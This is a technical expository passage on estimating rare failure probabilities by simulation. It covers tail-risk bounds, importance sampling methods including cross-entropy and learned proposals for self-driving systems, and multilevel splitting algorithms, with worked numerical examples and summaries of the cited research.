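Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst share of runs, such as the worst 1%. Unlike a quantile, it reflects how severe those cases are. Authors differ on which end of the distribution they average. The 2025 paper treats outcomes as rewards, so it averages the lowest share. It proves that the DKW band then gives upper and lower bounds that converge even when the maximum is unknown.

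The new methods are part of MODES. The table gives its estimates for three benchmark models, with the confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Runs | Mean | 0.3-quantile | Average of lowest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupon collecting | 100 | 13.11 (10.08 to ∞) | 10 (9 to 11) | 8.90 (4.56 to 10.14) |
| Coupon collecting | 1,000 | 12.90 (11.82 to ∞) | 10 (10 to 11) | 8.71 (7.28 to 9.21) |
| Leader election | 100 | 1.17 (0.89 to ∞) | 1 (1 to 1) | 1.00 (0.55 to 1.00) |
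| Embedded system | 1,000 | 0.33 (none) | 0.17 (0.15 to 0.19) | (none) |

The coupon model has 17 billion states, and a run's outcome is the number of draws it takes to collect 15 different coupons. The last column covers the 30% of runs that need the fewest draws. If each draw costs money, these are the runs with the smallest losses, so the column's finite upper limits do not apply to large losses.

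The quantity measured in the embedded system is the time it spends in danger. MODES could not find a lower limit on this time in the model's source text, so it gave no interval for the mean or the tail average. The paper gives 0.33 as the estimate of the tail average. This must be a mistake, because the average of the lowest 30% cannot exceed the 0.3-quantile, which is 0.17.

The impossibility result also applies to the average loss over the worst runs. This average is at least as large as the average over all runs, so a sound upper bound on it would also be an upper bound on the expected loss. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025), which also builds on DKW, therefore requires a known maximum loss for its upper bound.

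Even with a known maximum loss, the upper bound on a tail average is much looser than the one on the mean. In the earlier example, where half of the 738 runs lose 4 and half lose 8, the observed average of the worst 10% is 8. The upper-bound calculation moves 5% of all runs to the maximum loss of 100. Those runs make up half of the worst 10%, so the bound is 54, compared with 10.8 for the mean. For the worst 1%, the upper bound is 100, which is the maximum the analyst already knew.

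*Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) replaces the maximum loss with the assumption that the probability of large losses falls at least exponentially fast, at a known rate. An analyst who cannot derive that rate from the model is extrapolating, as with near-misses, and a severe accident with a separate cause may not follow the assumed curve.

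## Importance sampling: simulating a changed model and reweighting

When failures are rare, almost all runs of a plain simulation contain none. In importance sampling, the analyst instead simulates a changed model in which failures are common, called the proposal, and gives each run a weight that corrects for the change. Jégourel, Legay and Sedwards (2012) trace the idea to the Monte Carlo work of the Manhattan Project in *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking*. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) lists importance sampling as one of the two main ways to simulate rare events. The other, importance splitting, copies runs that have come close to failure.

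### Weighting a run by its likelihood ratio

The weight of a run is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. In the three-state chain for the robot, the probability of a collision within three steps was 0.0019. Suppose the proposal moves from "clear" to "near" with probability 0.5 instead of 0.1, and from "near" to "collision" with probability 0.5 instead of 0.01. Two different runs lead to a collision:

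| Run | Original probability | Proposal probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear, near, collision | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.004 |
| clear, clear, near, collision | 0.0009 | 0.125 | 0.0072 |

Now 37.5% of runs fail. The analyst adds up the weights of the failing runs and divides by the total number of runs. The expected result is 0.25 × 0.004 + 0.125 × 0.0072 = 0.0019, the original failure probability. This works for any model, because each failing run contributes its proposal probability times its weight to the expected result, and that product is its original probability.

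The proposal must be able to produce every failing run. If it always moved from "clear" to "near" and then to "collision", every run would have weight 0.001, so the estimate would always be 0.001 and would miss almost half of the failure probability.

Reweighting can also estimate an expected loss. The earlier chain loses 1,000 with probability 0.001, so its expected loss is 1. If the proposal produces this loss in half of all runs, each run with the loss has weight 0.002 and contributes 1,000 × 0.002 = 2. The average of 500 runs is then usually between 0.9 and 1.1.

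### The variance and the ideal proposal

Each run contributes its weight W if it fails and 0 if it does not. The variance of this contribution is the mean of its square minus p². Under the proposal, the mean of the square is the sum, over all failing runs, of proposal probability × W². Since proposal probability × W is the original probability, this equals the sum of original probability × W. Dividing by p² gives

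relative variance = (average weight of the original model's failures) / p − 1

By the normal approximation, the number of runs needed for a relative error of 10% at 95% confidence is about 384 times the relative variance. In plain simulation every weight is 1, so the relative variance is 1/p − 1, and the robot chain needs about 202,000 runs. With the proposal above, the relative variance is 1.9, and about 730 runs are enough.

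The variance is zero if every failing run has weight p. The proposal must then produce only failing runs, each in proportion to its original probability. For the robot chain, it must produce the two runs in the table with probabilities 0.001/0.0019 = 53% and 47%.

The analyst can also build this ideal proposal one step at a time. Let v(x) be the probability of failing from state x within the time left. The ideal probability of moving from x to z is

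(original probability of moving from x to z) × v(z) / v(x)

With three steps left, v is 0.0019 in "clear" and 0.01 after a move to "near", so the ideal proposal makes this move with probability 0.1 × 0.01 / 0.0019 = 53%. These values of v come from the backward calculation used in exhaustive model checking, and that calculation already gives p. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) gives the same formula for testing autonomous systems and suggests solving for v approximately. An approximate v still leads to an unbiased estimate as long as every failing run remains possible, but a poor approximation increases the variance.

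### Exponential tilting

Exponential tilting changes the distribution of a random number X by multiplying the density at each x by e^(sx), then dividing by the mean of e^(sX) so that the total probability is still 1. This mean is the exponential moment from the derivation of Okamoto's bound. Tilting a standard normal variable only shifts its mean from 0 to s, and the weight of an outcome x is e^(s²/2 − sx).

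Suppose a controller fails when a standard normal sensor error exceeds 4.75, which happens with a probability of about one in a million. The analyst shifts the mean to 4.75, so about half of the runs fail. A run exactly at the threshold has weight e^(−4.75²/2), or about 0.0000126, and runs beyond it have smaller weights.

The original density times the weight is e^(s²) times the normal density at x + s. Adding this up over all x above 4.75 gives the mean squared contribution:

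e^(4.75²) × P(X > 9.5) = 6.6 × 10^(−12)

The second moment is 6.4 times p², so the relative variance is 5.4. The estimate takes about 2,100 runs, compared with 384 million for plain simulation when p is one in a million.

Jégourel and colleagues require a proposal to make failures frequent and to distribute them much as the original model does. If the analyst shifts the mean to 9.5, she meets only the first requirement. Practically every run fails, yet she needs about 130 million runs. More than nine in ten of the original model's failures lie between 4.75 and 5.25, but only about one run in 100,000 from this proposal falls in that range, and those few runs carry almost all the weight.

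With the mean at the threshold, the number of runs grows very slowly as failures become rarer. A failure probability of one in a trillion corresponds to a threshold of about 7.03 and takes about 3,100 runs. A method has bounded relative error if its relative variance stays below a fixed limit however small the failure probability p becomes, so that the same number of runs is enough for every p. Tilting a normal variable comes close to this standard but does not meet it, because the relative variance grows roughly in proportion to the threshold. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, use a weaker criterion, asymptotic efficiency, which requires the number of runs to grow more slowly than any power of 1/p. Tilting a normal variable meets this criterion.

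If failures lie in several separate regions, the usual method is to sample from a mixture of tilted distributions, one aimed at the most likely failure in each region.

### The cross-entropy method

For most simulators, nobody knows in advance which random inputs cause failures. The cross-entropy method, associated with Reuven Rubinstein, uses trial runs to find a proposal. The analyst chooses a family of proposals with adjustable parameters, such as normal distributions with any mean, and looks for the member closest to the ideal proposal. The method measures distance by cross-entropy, which here is the average, over the ideal proposal's runs, of ln(ideal probability / proposal probability).

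Only the proposal probability depends on the parameters. Minimising the distance therefore means choosing the parameters that make the original model's failures as probable as possible, which is an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit to failing runs. Early pilot runs contain no failures, so the method first fits to the runs that came closest:

1. Simulate a batch of pilot runs, say 1,000, from the current proposal, starting with the original model. Score each run by how near it came to failure.
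2. Keep the elite samples, which are the 10% of runs with the highest scores. If more than 10% of the runs fail, keep all the failing runs instead.
3. Choose the new parameters that maximise the sum, over the elite samples, of weight × ln(probability of the run under the new parameters).
4. Repeat with the new proposal until the elite samples are all failures. After that last refit, simulate a fresh batch and estimate p from it.

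In the sensor example, the best new mean in step 3 is the weighted average of the elite samples. Apart from sampling noise, the first batch has its elite line at 1.28 and moves the mean from 0 to 1.76. The next two batches move it to 3.32 and 4.80. In the fourth, more than half of the runs fail, and the final mean is 4.95. This proposal also needs about 2,100 runs, so the whole procedure takes about 6,100. The analyst doesn't need to know the best mean in advance.

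### One parameter for each command

Jégourel and colleagues construct the proposal for a Markov chain by changing rates in the model's source text, because a large model has too many transition probabilities to change each one separately. The source text consists of guarded commands, which are rules with a condition, a rate and an effect, such as "if a pump is working, it breaks at rate 0.001". In each state, a command whose condition holds comes next with probability equal to its rate divided by the total rate of all such commands. The proposal multiplies each command's rate by its own parameter, which is the same in all states.

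After each batch, the algorithm multiplies each command's parameter by a ratio. The ratio is how often the command occurred in the runs that reached the rare event, divided by how often the current proposal would be expected to choose it in the states those runs visited. Both counts use the runs' weights. If a command does not occur, the algorithm halves its parameter instead of setting it to zero, because a command with parameter zero could never occur again.

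The algorithm has no elite step, so the first batch must contain at least one run that reaches the event. Jégourel and colleagues tried random parameters until this happened. They prove that the fitting problem has a single best solution, apart from a common scale factor, but they don't prove that the algorithm always converges to it.

The first experiment was a chemical network in which molecules A and B combine into C, which decays into D and then E. It starts with 1,000 molecules each of A and B and has about 10^15 states, but only three commands and so three parameters. The rare events were unusually high peaks, such as at least 470 molecules of D at once. Finding a starting point took at most ten batches of 1,000 runs with random parameters, and fitting the parameters took 20 more batches of 1,000. The variance fell by a factor of about ten million compared with plain simulation. For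 this event, the share of successful runs can fall while the proposal improves, because the algorithm optimizes the mix of runs rather than the number of successes.

The improvement in the chemical model is estimated from the weighted runs, and such estimates can be far too optimistic. The second experiment could be checked independently because its model has 40,320 states, few enough for PRISM to calculate the answer. The model describes a system with six types of components that break and are repaired, and the experiment estimated the probability that all components of one type are broken before the system returns to full working order. With 10,000 runs per batch, the average estimate was within 1.7% of PRISM's value, and the variance was more than 100,000 times smaller than in plain simulation. The algorithm made repairs rarer but did not eliminate them all, because some failures happen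 despite a repair along the way.

Changing three parameters cannot reproduce a proposal that adjusts every state separately. *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015) points out that changing a model's parameters may not produce the ideal proposal at all. Even when it can, finding that proposal usually requires going through all the transitions, which sampling is supposed to avoid.

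### Following the most likely paths to failure

Path-ZVA (ZVA stands for "zero-variance approximation") replaces the unknown v in the formula for the ideal proposal with the probability of the most likely paths to failure. Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues (2018) designed it for systems whose components break much more slowly than they are repaired, to estimate the probability that the whole system fails before it returns to full working order.

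One of their examples has two types of component, four of each, and fails when all four of one type are broken. Each breakage is about a hundred times slower than a repair. The first breakage is certain to happen and equally likely to be of either type. On a direct path to failure, the other three components of that type then break before any repair, each with probability of about 0.01. The two direct paths together have probability 2 × 0.5 × 0.01³, or about one in a million. Any path that includes a repair needs an extra breakage and is about a hundred times less likely.

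The algorithm expresses every transition probability as a power of a small number ε, here 0.01. The exponent is usually one for a breakage and zero for a repair. The algorithm first searches outwards from the start, using the exponents as distances, until it has found all the states that are no further from the start than system failure. Then it works backwards from failure to calculate v for these states. A simulation run follows the proposal while it stays among these states and follows the original probabilities once it leaves.

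To see why this works, take a run that stays among the explored states. At each step, the weight gains a factor of about v(current state)/v(next state). Multiplied along the run, the intermediate values cancel and leave v(start), so every such failing run has roughly the same weight, close to p. Reijsbergen and colleagues prove that the method has bounded relative error as ε approaches zero under three conditions:

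- The guess v has the right power of ε in every explored state, up to a constant factor.
- The number of explored states and their neighbours is finite.
- The explored part contains no loops made up only of likely transitions. The algorithm finds such loops and removes them by a separate calculation.

If v is the exact total probability of the most likely paths, the relative variance even goes to zero. The theorem covers a fixed system whose breakages become ever rarer, but not systems made safer by adding spare components.

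In the example with eight components, 10,000 runs gave an estimate of one in a million with a 95% interval of ±0.03%. Balanced failure biasing, an older method that only makes breakages more frequent, gave ±1.5%. Plain simulation produced no failures. The ±0.03% precision comes mostly from the preparation, since the two direct paths account for nearly all of p.

Reijsbergen and colleagues also tried larger models. The table shows the half-width of the 95% interval for the share of time each system is down. That share is about two in a hundred million for the database and three in ten billion for the control system. Plain simulation and Path-ZVA each had two minutes of simulation. Carrasco's method, published in 2006, is also based on the distance to failure. Its figures come from older hardware and different software.

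| Model | States | Plain simulation | Path-ZVA | Carrasco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database system | 15 billion | 8.1% | 0.19% | 0.23% |
| Control system | 1.9 trillion | 51% | 0.38% | 0.15% |

For the control system, Path-ZVA also needed eight minutes of preparation, and Carrasco's method was still more precise. But Path-ZVA applies to more models, including those with loops of likely transitions.

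For another version of the database system, PRISM calculated the failure probability under three repair policies, typically within a second, so sampling was unnecessary. Under a first-come-first-served policy, the model must record the order of breakages and has 2.1 billion states. Path-ZVA explored about 5,000 of them and, with the smallest ε tested, estimated the failure probability at 1.07 in 100,000, within 2.5%, in less than a minute.

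The method is less effective when a system is reliable because it has many spares, rather than because its parts rarely break. The search then has to cover many more states, and a large number of slightly longer paths can have a higher total probability than the most likely paths.

### Weights on long runs

The analyst needs to be able to change the simulator's random draws and to calculate the probability of each draw under both models. If the simulator draws its random numbers internally and does not reveal their distribution, she cannot calculate a weight. She does not need formulas for everything else in the simulator. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, change only the disturbances, such as sensor noise or gusts of wind. The probabilities of the vehicle's own reactions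 appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the weight and cancel. The weight is then a product with one factor per time step:

(original probability of the disturbance) / (proposal probability of the disturbance)

The analyst must still have the right disturbance probabilities, because any error in them carries over into the weights.

On long runs, the product can vary enormously. Suppose the robot's sensor misses each of 1,000 readings with probability 0.01, and the controller fails if it misses at least 30 of them, which has a probability of about two in ten million. If the analyst simulates with a miss rate of 0.03, each miss multiplies the weight by 1/3 and each good reading multiplies it by 0.99/0.97. A run with 30 misses then has weight 0.0000019, and each further miss divides the weight by about three. Because the weights of failing runs stay small and similar, about 2,400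 runs are enough, whereas plain simulation needs 1.9 billion.

Suppose instead that the controller fails only if the sensor misses the last three readings, which has a probability of one in a million. If the analyst raises the miss rate to 0.03 at all 1,000 readings, the 997 irrelevant readings still multiply the weight by random factors. Each factor raises the mean square by only 1.4%, but together they raise it about 800,000-fold. The method would need about 30,000 times as many runs as plain simulation. A proposal that raises the miss rate only at the last three readings, to 0.5, needs about 2,700 runs.

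The proposal should therefore change the draws only in states where they matter. For a complicated controller, these states are too hard to find by hand, so researchers train neural networks to find them.

### Simulated driving and learned controllers

Before 2025, most of this work used small test problems. Bai and colleagues estimated how often random noise in an image of a handwritten digit makes a small neural network misread it. After a week, their search for the most likely misreadings had found 100 and was still incomplete. Proposals that used between one and 41 of these misreadings, with 100,000 runs each, gave nearly the same estimates. These agreed with the results of ten million plain runs wherever the plain runs contained enough errors for a comparison. Using only a few of the misreadings is a shortcut that can cause underestimates.

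Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, trained state-dependent proposals with algorithms that resemble reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Delecki and colleagues consider that approach too noisy for long runs. Their neural network takes the current state and returns a normal distribution for the next disturbance. Training starts with a smoothed definition of failure that gives near-misses a little weight, so the network can learn before it finds any failures. On four test systems it estimated p more accurately than plain simulation and earlier importance sampling. On one of them, an upright pendulum, it learned to push the pendulum in the direction it was already leaning.

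Research in 2025 turned to diffusion models, the type of neural network behind many image generators, to produce sequences of sensor errors that lead to crashes. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) applies them to a simulated car crossing an intersection in 24 time steps. Checking such a sampler requires real failures for comparison. For *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), researchers ran about 800 million plain simulations over three weeks and obtained 5,020 crashes, or about one in 160,000 runs. Running that many simulations is possible only with a very fast simulator.

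*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, July 2026) reports the first tests of two such methods on a commercial self-driving truck system. In the simulations, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of its position. The truck never crashed in 2,000 plain simulations, which took 26 hours. By the rule of three, this shows only that p is below 0.0015 with 95% confidence.

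Adaptive stress testing, which trains a program to cause crashes with noise that is as likely as possible, produced a crash in 95% of 300 runs. The diffusion method starts from ordinary noise sequences, keeps the least safe 30%, retrains on them and repeats, much like the elite step of the cross-entropy method. It produced nine crashes in 300 runs. In four, the truck could not have braked hard enough, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planning software.

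Warner and colleagues use these methods to find and classify failures, not to measure how likely they are, and the crash rates are not estimates of p. The noise sequences from stress testing were far less probable than those from the diffusion model, so the crashes behind stress testing's 95% rate would get little weight after reweighting. Estimating p would also require the probability that the learned sampler gives to each sequence, which is hard to calculate for a diffusion model. The noise came from a specification that the researchers treat as an upper limit on sensor error, not from measurements of a real sensor.

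Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, do calculate a probability, with a bound that holds at any finite number of runs. They first learn roughly which starting conditions lead to failure. A share α of the runs then starts in that region, and the rest start from the original distribution. With this "defensive mixture", no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). If V is the observed variance of the contributions and n the number of runs, p is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

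estimate + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)(1 − α))

The method was tested on a car braking behind another car and on a simulated quadrotor that has to stay within a range of heights. The quadrotor's failure probability was about 0.0137. With a million runs and an error probability of one in a million, the method gave an upper bound of 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 for the exact binomial bound from plain simulation.

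Both test systems fail in roughly 1% of runs, and the advantage does not carry over to rare failures, because the last term of the bound does not depend on the failure probability p. With α = 0.15 and 95% confidence, that term is about 10/n, so it takes ten million runs to bring it down to one in a million. Three million plain runs without a failure are already enough to bound p by one in a million at the same confidence.

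The same inequality gives a much tighter bound if the analyst knows a smaller maximum weight for failing runs. In the example with normally distributed sensor error, no failing run can have a weight above 0.0000126, and about 6,100 runs typically give a 95% upper bound only 10% above the estimate. This maximum can be calculated because every failure is known to lie beyond 4.75, but nobody has such a description of where a learned driving system fails.

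## Multilevel splitting and subset simulation

Multilevel splitting makes rare failures more frequent in simulation without changing the model's probabilities. The analyst copies the runs that have come closest to failure and continues each copy with new random numbers. Walter (2014) dates the idea to the mid-1950s in *Moving Particles* and credits it to Kahn and Harris and to Rosenbluth and Rosenbluth. The classic example is a neutron crossing a thick radiation shield.

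### Six levels of one in ten

Suppose that one neutron in a million gets through the shield. The analyst divides the shield into six layers so that a neutron entering any layer has a 10% chance of crossing it. The far side of each layer is a splitting level. A neutron cannot reach a level without passing all the earlier ones, so

p = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(level 6, given level 5) = 0.1^6

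The analyst estimates each factor separately. She simulates N neutrons from the start and records the share that reach level 1. She then starts N new runs from the states those neutrons were in when they reached it, records the share that reach level 2, and so on. The estimate of p is the product of the six shares.

If the true share is 0.1, its estimate from N runs has relative variance (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × N) = 9/N. When the errors are small and independent, the relative variances of the six factors add, so the product has relative variance 54/N. A relative error of 10% at 95% confidence then requires 384 × 54, or about 20,700, runs per level. The total is about 124,000 runs, compared with 384 million for plain simulation.

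The table shows the total for other numbers of levels, always with equal conditional probabilities.

| Levels | Probability of passing each | Relative variance × N | Total runs for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 384 million |
| 2 | 0.001 | 1,998 | 1.5 million |
| 3 | 0.01 | 297 | 342,000 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 54 | 124,000 |
| 12 | 0.32 | 26 | 120,000 |
| 138 | 0.90 | 14.5 | 770,000 |

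The total rises again in the last row because the table counts a run across one very thin layer as a full run. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset point out in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (2014) that the variance for a given number of levels is smallest when all the conditional probabilities are equal, and that adding levels keeps reducing it. The table's figures also assume that every neutron at a level has the same chance of reaching the next one. If some have a much better chance than others, the estimate is less precise.

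### Copying a run without knowing its probability

Unlike importance sampling, splitting does not require the probabilities of the random draws, because every run follows the original model. The analyst only has to save the state of a run and restart the simulator from it with new random numbers. This works even if the analyst cannot see how the simulator draws them.

The saved state must be complete. For the robot, it includes the janitor's position, the controller's memory, the number of steps already taken and whatever else the computer needs to decide whether the property holds. *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* gives an example of a property that makes this difficult: "within 1,000 steps, the robot either docks or begins 50 steps of standing still". To check it, the computer may have to store what happened on many earlier steps and copy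 this record with every run. The paper therefore restricts the logic to properties whose records stay small whatever their time limits.

### Fixed splitting, fixed effort and RESTART

The simplest algorithm makes a fixed number of copies whenever a run reaches a level. *Rare event simulation for non-Markovian repairable fault trees* (Budde, Biagi and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with a coin that lands heads with probability 1/80. The rare event is at least three heads in eight flips, which has a probability of about one in 9,600. If the first flip is heads, the simulator replaces the run with seven copies. If one of those also gets heads on the second flip, the simulator replaces it with five copies. Each of these copies that reaches three heads counts as 1/7 × 1/5 = 1/35 of a success, because one original run can become 35 copies.

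The number of copies is hard to choose in advance. Suppose the analyst starts 1,000 runs, has six levels and makes ten copies each time a run passes a level. If the true chance of passing each level is 0.1, every stage has about 1,000 runs. If it is 0.2, the number of runs doubles at each stage and the last stage has about 32,000. If it is 0.05, the last stage has about 31 runs, and only one or two of them reach the failure state.

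Fixed effort avoids this by simulating the same number of runs at every stage. In *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021), the algorithm draws the starting states for the next stage at random from the runs that reached the level. If 80 of 1,000 runs reach it, each starts 12.5 new runs on average. The estimate is the product of the shares of runs that reach each level. If no run reaches some level, the algorithm stops and the estimate is zero. *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* describes a version for many processors that reduces communication between them by continuing the successful runs and replacing only the unsuccessful ones.

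RESTART, which Manuel and José Villén-Altamirano published in 1991, also stops runs that have moved away from failure. Suppose the robot's only level is coming within one metre of the janitor, and the simulator replaces each run that gets there with ten:

1. When the original run comes within a metre, the simulator makes nine copies. All ten runs continue, each with weight 1/10.
2. When a copy moves back beyond a metre, the simulator stops it.
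3. When the original moves back beyond a metre, it continues alone with weight 1. If it comes within a metre again, the simulator makes nine new copies.

With several levels, each copy stops when it falls below the level at which the simulator created it. The original run never stops early, so RESTART can also estimate long-run quantities, such as the share of time a system is down.

### Replacing the worst run

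All three algorithms need levels chosen in advance, and a badly placed level can ruin the estimate. If the chance of passing one level is 0.001 instead of 0.1, there is a 37% chance that none of 1,000 runs pass it.

Adaptive multilevel splitting finds the levels during the simulation. It needs a score that says how near a run is to failure, such as the distance a neutron has travelled. *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2018) describes the version that discards one run at a time:

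1. Simulate N runs to the end and record the highest score each one reached.
2. Find the run whose highest score is lowest, and call that score z.
3. Discard this run. Choose one of the others at random, copy it up to the moment when its score first exceeds z, and continue the copy to the end with new random numbers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all N runs have failed. If this took J replacements, the estimate of p is (1 − 1/N)^J.

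Each replacement raises the level to a score that about 1 − 1/N of the current runs exceed. The probability estimate is the product of these fractions.

### Why the number of replacements follows a Poisson distribution

In the idealised algorithm, each replacement is an independent draw from all runs that score above z. The distribution of J then depends only on N and p.

Let S(z) be the probability that a run's highest score exceeds z, and let the run's depth be −ln S(highest score). If the highest score has a continuous distribution, S(highest score) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Depth then exceeds t with probability e^(−t), so it has an exponential distribution with mean 1, whatever the model. A run fails if its depth is at least −ln p, where p is the probability of failure, which is 13.8 when p is one in a million.

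Suppose the algorithm discards a run of depth d. The replacement is a random run with depth greater than d. The exponential distribution has no memory, so the new depth is d plus a fresh exponential amount with mean 1. Each of the N places in the population therefore moves towards failure in independent exponential jumps. The depths at which one place stops along the way form a Poisson process, and the number of stops before 13.8 has a Poisson distribution with mean 13.8. Each of these stops causes one replacement. Adding up all N places, J has a Poisson distribution with mean

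−N ln p

If J is Poisson with mean λ, the mean of c^J is e^(−λ(1 − c)). Setting c = 1 − 1/N gives a mean estimate of e^(ln p) = p, so the estimate is unbiased. The same formula with c² gives its relative variance:

p^(−1/N) − 1 ≈ −ln p / N

With 1,000 runs and p of one in a million, the algorithm makes about 13,800 replacements, and the relative error (one standard deviation) is 12%. Including the first 1,000, it simulates about 14,800 runs, many of them only in part. Plain simulation needs about 72 million runs for the same precision.

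The interval for p comes from an interval for the mean of J. If J is 13,816, its standard deviation is about √13,816 ≈ 118, so the 95% confidence interval for its mean is about 13,586 to 14,046. Dividing by 1,000 and reversing the logarithm gives an interval for p of 0.79 to 1.26 in a million. Walter derives a similar interval from the normal approximation. In the idealised setting, exact limits for a Poisson mean, the counterpart of the Clopper–Pearson limits, would give an interval that is sound for any N.

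### Many processors and imperfect copies

Replacing one run at a time leaves most of a parallel computer idle. Bréhier and colleagues prove that the idealised estimate stays unbiased when the algorithm replaces the k worst runs together and multiplies the result by the share of runs that have failed at the end. They also show that k = 1 gives the lowest variance and needs the least computation when N is large, but the loss from a larger k can be small. With 1,000 runs and p of one in a million, replacing 100 at a time lets 100 processors work at once and raises the relative error from 11.8% to about 12.1%.

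Walter's solution follows from the Poisson result. Since the places in the population move independently, 100 computers can each apply the algorithm to ten runs, and the total number of replacements has the same distribution as in a single population of 1,000. Walter divided 1,000 runs in eight different ways and repeated each calculation 100 times, on problems including one with p of about five in a hundred billion. The estimates were nearly the same as long as each computer had at least ten runs.

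*Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* suggests using the adaptive algorithm only to find good levels, then making the main estimate with fixed levels. The fixed-level algorithm does not have to store the complete history of every run.

The idealised assumption holds exactly only in special cases. One is when a single continuously changing number describes the whole state, as for a particle moving along a line. Every run that reaches z is then in the same state, so restarting from there gives an exact draw. The robot's runs, however, differ in speed, direction and sensor readings when they come within a metre of the janitor. Copies of one run share these features, so the replacements are not independent draws, and the real error is usually larger than the formula gives. Bréhier and colleagues regard the idealised results as the best performance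 the algorithm could reach, and add that the estimate can be proved unbiased without the idealised assumption.

### The importance function

The importance function is the score that defines the levels. An ideal importance function ranks states by v(x), their probability of going on to fail. The ideal importance sampling proposal also requires v(x), but splitting needs only the order of the states, not the values. With fixed levels, a poor ranking leaves the estimate unbiased but increases its variance. The analyst may not notice this if the ranking steers the copies away from an entire route to failure.

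The number of heads so far, an obvious importance function for the coin, gives the same score of 2 to a run with two heads and six flips left, which succeeds 7.3% of the time, and to a run with two heads and one flip left, which succeeds 1.25% of the time. Budde, Biagi and colleagues mention another candidate, the number of heads multiplied by the number of flips left. It separates those two runs but ranks some others in the wrong order. For example, a run with one head and seven flips left scores 7 and succeeds 0.3% of the time, while the run with two heads and one flip left scores only 2 but succeeds 1.25% of the time.

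With a poorly chosen importance function, splitting can be no more efficient than plain simulation. The earlier controller fails only if its sensor misses the last three of 1,000 readings. If the importance function counts all misses in the run, the algorithm copies runs with many early misses, and each copy still has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. If it counts only misses among the last three readings, there are three levels, each with conditional probability 0.01, and a 10% error takes about 342,000 runs, most of which simulate only the last one or two readings. Importance sampling with the best proposal took about 2,700 runs, but the analyst had to know the sensor's miss rate.

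### Building the importance function from the model

For models written in a formal language, software can construct the importance function by searching backwards from failure. The search finds each state's distance, the smallest number of transitions from that state to failure. The state's importance is the largest distance in the model minus its own distance. The search ignores transition probabilities.

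Searching all states takes too much computation for large models, so Budde, Biagi and colleagues build the importance function from a fault tree, a diagram that shows how component failures combine to make a whole system fail. A railway signalling system, for example, might fail only if both its high-voltage cabinet and its relay cabinet have failed. Their software gives each component its own importance function and combines these functions following the structure of the tree. The method works with any distribution of failure and repair times, and the analyst only has to supply the tree. Budde, Biagi and colleagues compared it with plain simulation, using the same computing time, on increasingly reliable versions of several systems. For the most reliable versions of every system, splitting gave the narrowest intervals.

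After building an importance function, the software must choose which of the function's values to use as levels. If there are too few levels, most runs never reach the next one, and if there are too many, the computer spends its time copying runs.

### Failures that depend on timing

Counting transitions can be misleading when a failure depends on timing. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that fails if its mains power fails while its backup battery is being replaced. The battery needs replacing after 9.8 to 12 time units, and the replacement takes at most 0.1. The mains power fails after 18 to 20 time units.

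The shortest route to failure has four steps: the battery goes out, comes back and goes out again, and then the power fails. This happens only if both batteries last close to the minimum and the power lasts close to 20 time units. Counting transitions without considering their timing gives only two steps, because it includes a route where the power fails during the first battery replacement. That route is impossible, since the first replacement is always over by time 12.1 and the power cannot fail before time 18.

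The simulator draws the time of each event in advance, so the importance function can use these times. The software searches backwards as before, but also computes which combinations of remaining times can still lead to failure along each route. If the first battery will last 9.9 time units and the power 19.9, failure is four steps away. If the power will last only 18.4, the shortest route to failure has 14 steps.

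Dengler and colleagues tested the method on a system with four components that fails only if they break down in a particular order. About 318 million plain runs gave an estimate of 0.52 in a million for p. These runs took 30 hours. They then gave each method 30 minutes. All figures except the number of runs are in millionths.

| Method | Estimate | Half-width of 95% interval | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
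| Plain simulation | 0.18 | 0.36 | 5.4 million |
| Splitting, transitions only | 0.71 | 0.70 | 321,000 |
| Splitting with times, search depth 6 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 333,000 |
| Splitting with times, search depth 10 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 335,000 |
| Splitting with times, search depth 22 | 1.1 | 0.46 | 152,000 |

The search depth is the number of transitions the software traces back from failure. The shortest route to failure has ten events, so a deeper search adds levels that do not help.

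Plain simulation looks better in the table than it is, because its interval is based on a single failure. A typical batch of that size has about three failures and a half-width of about 0.6. Splitting with a search depth of 10 gave an interval about a quarter as wide as that, and plain simulation would need roughly 19 times as many runs to match it. Each row is one experiment, so the ranking of the better settings could be due to chance. Dengler and colleagues also say that they designed the model to show the effect.

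The method still depends on the times the simulator draws, and most draws rule out the short route from the start. In *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, Dengler, Budde and Carnevali (2026) therefore let the simulator redraw the remaining time of every pending event, given how long it has already been pending. This leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The importance function is then based on all the times that are still possible instead of the one drawn. The software can also stop any run that can no longer fail before the time limit.

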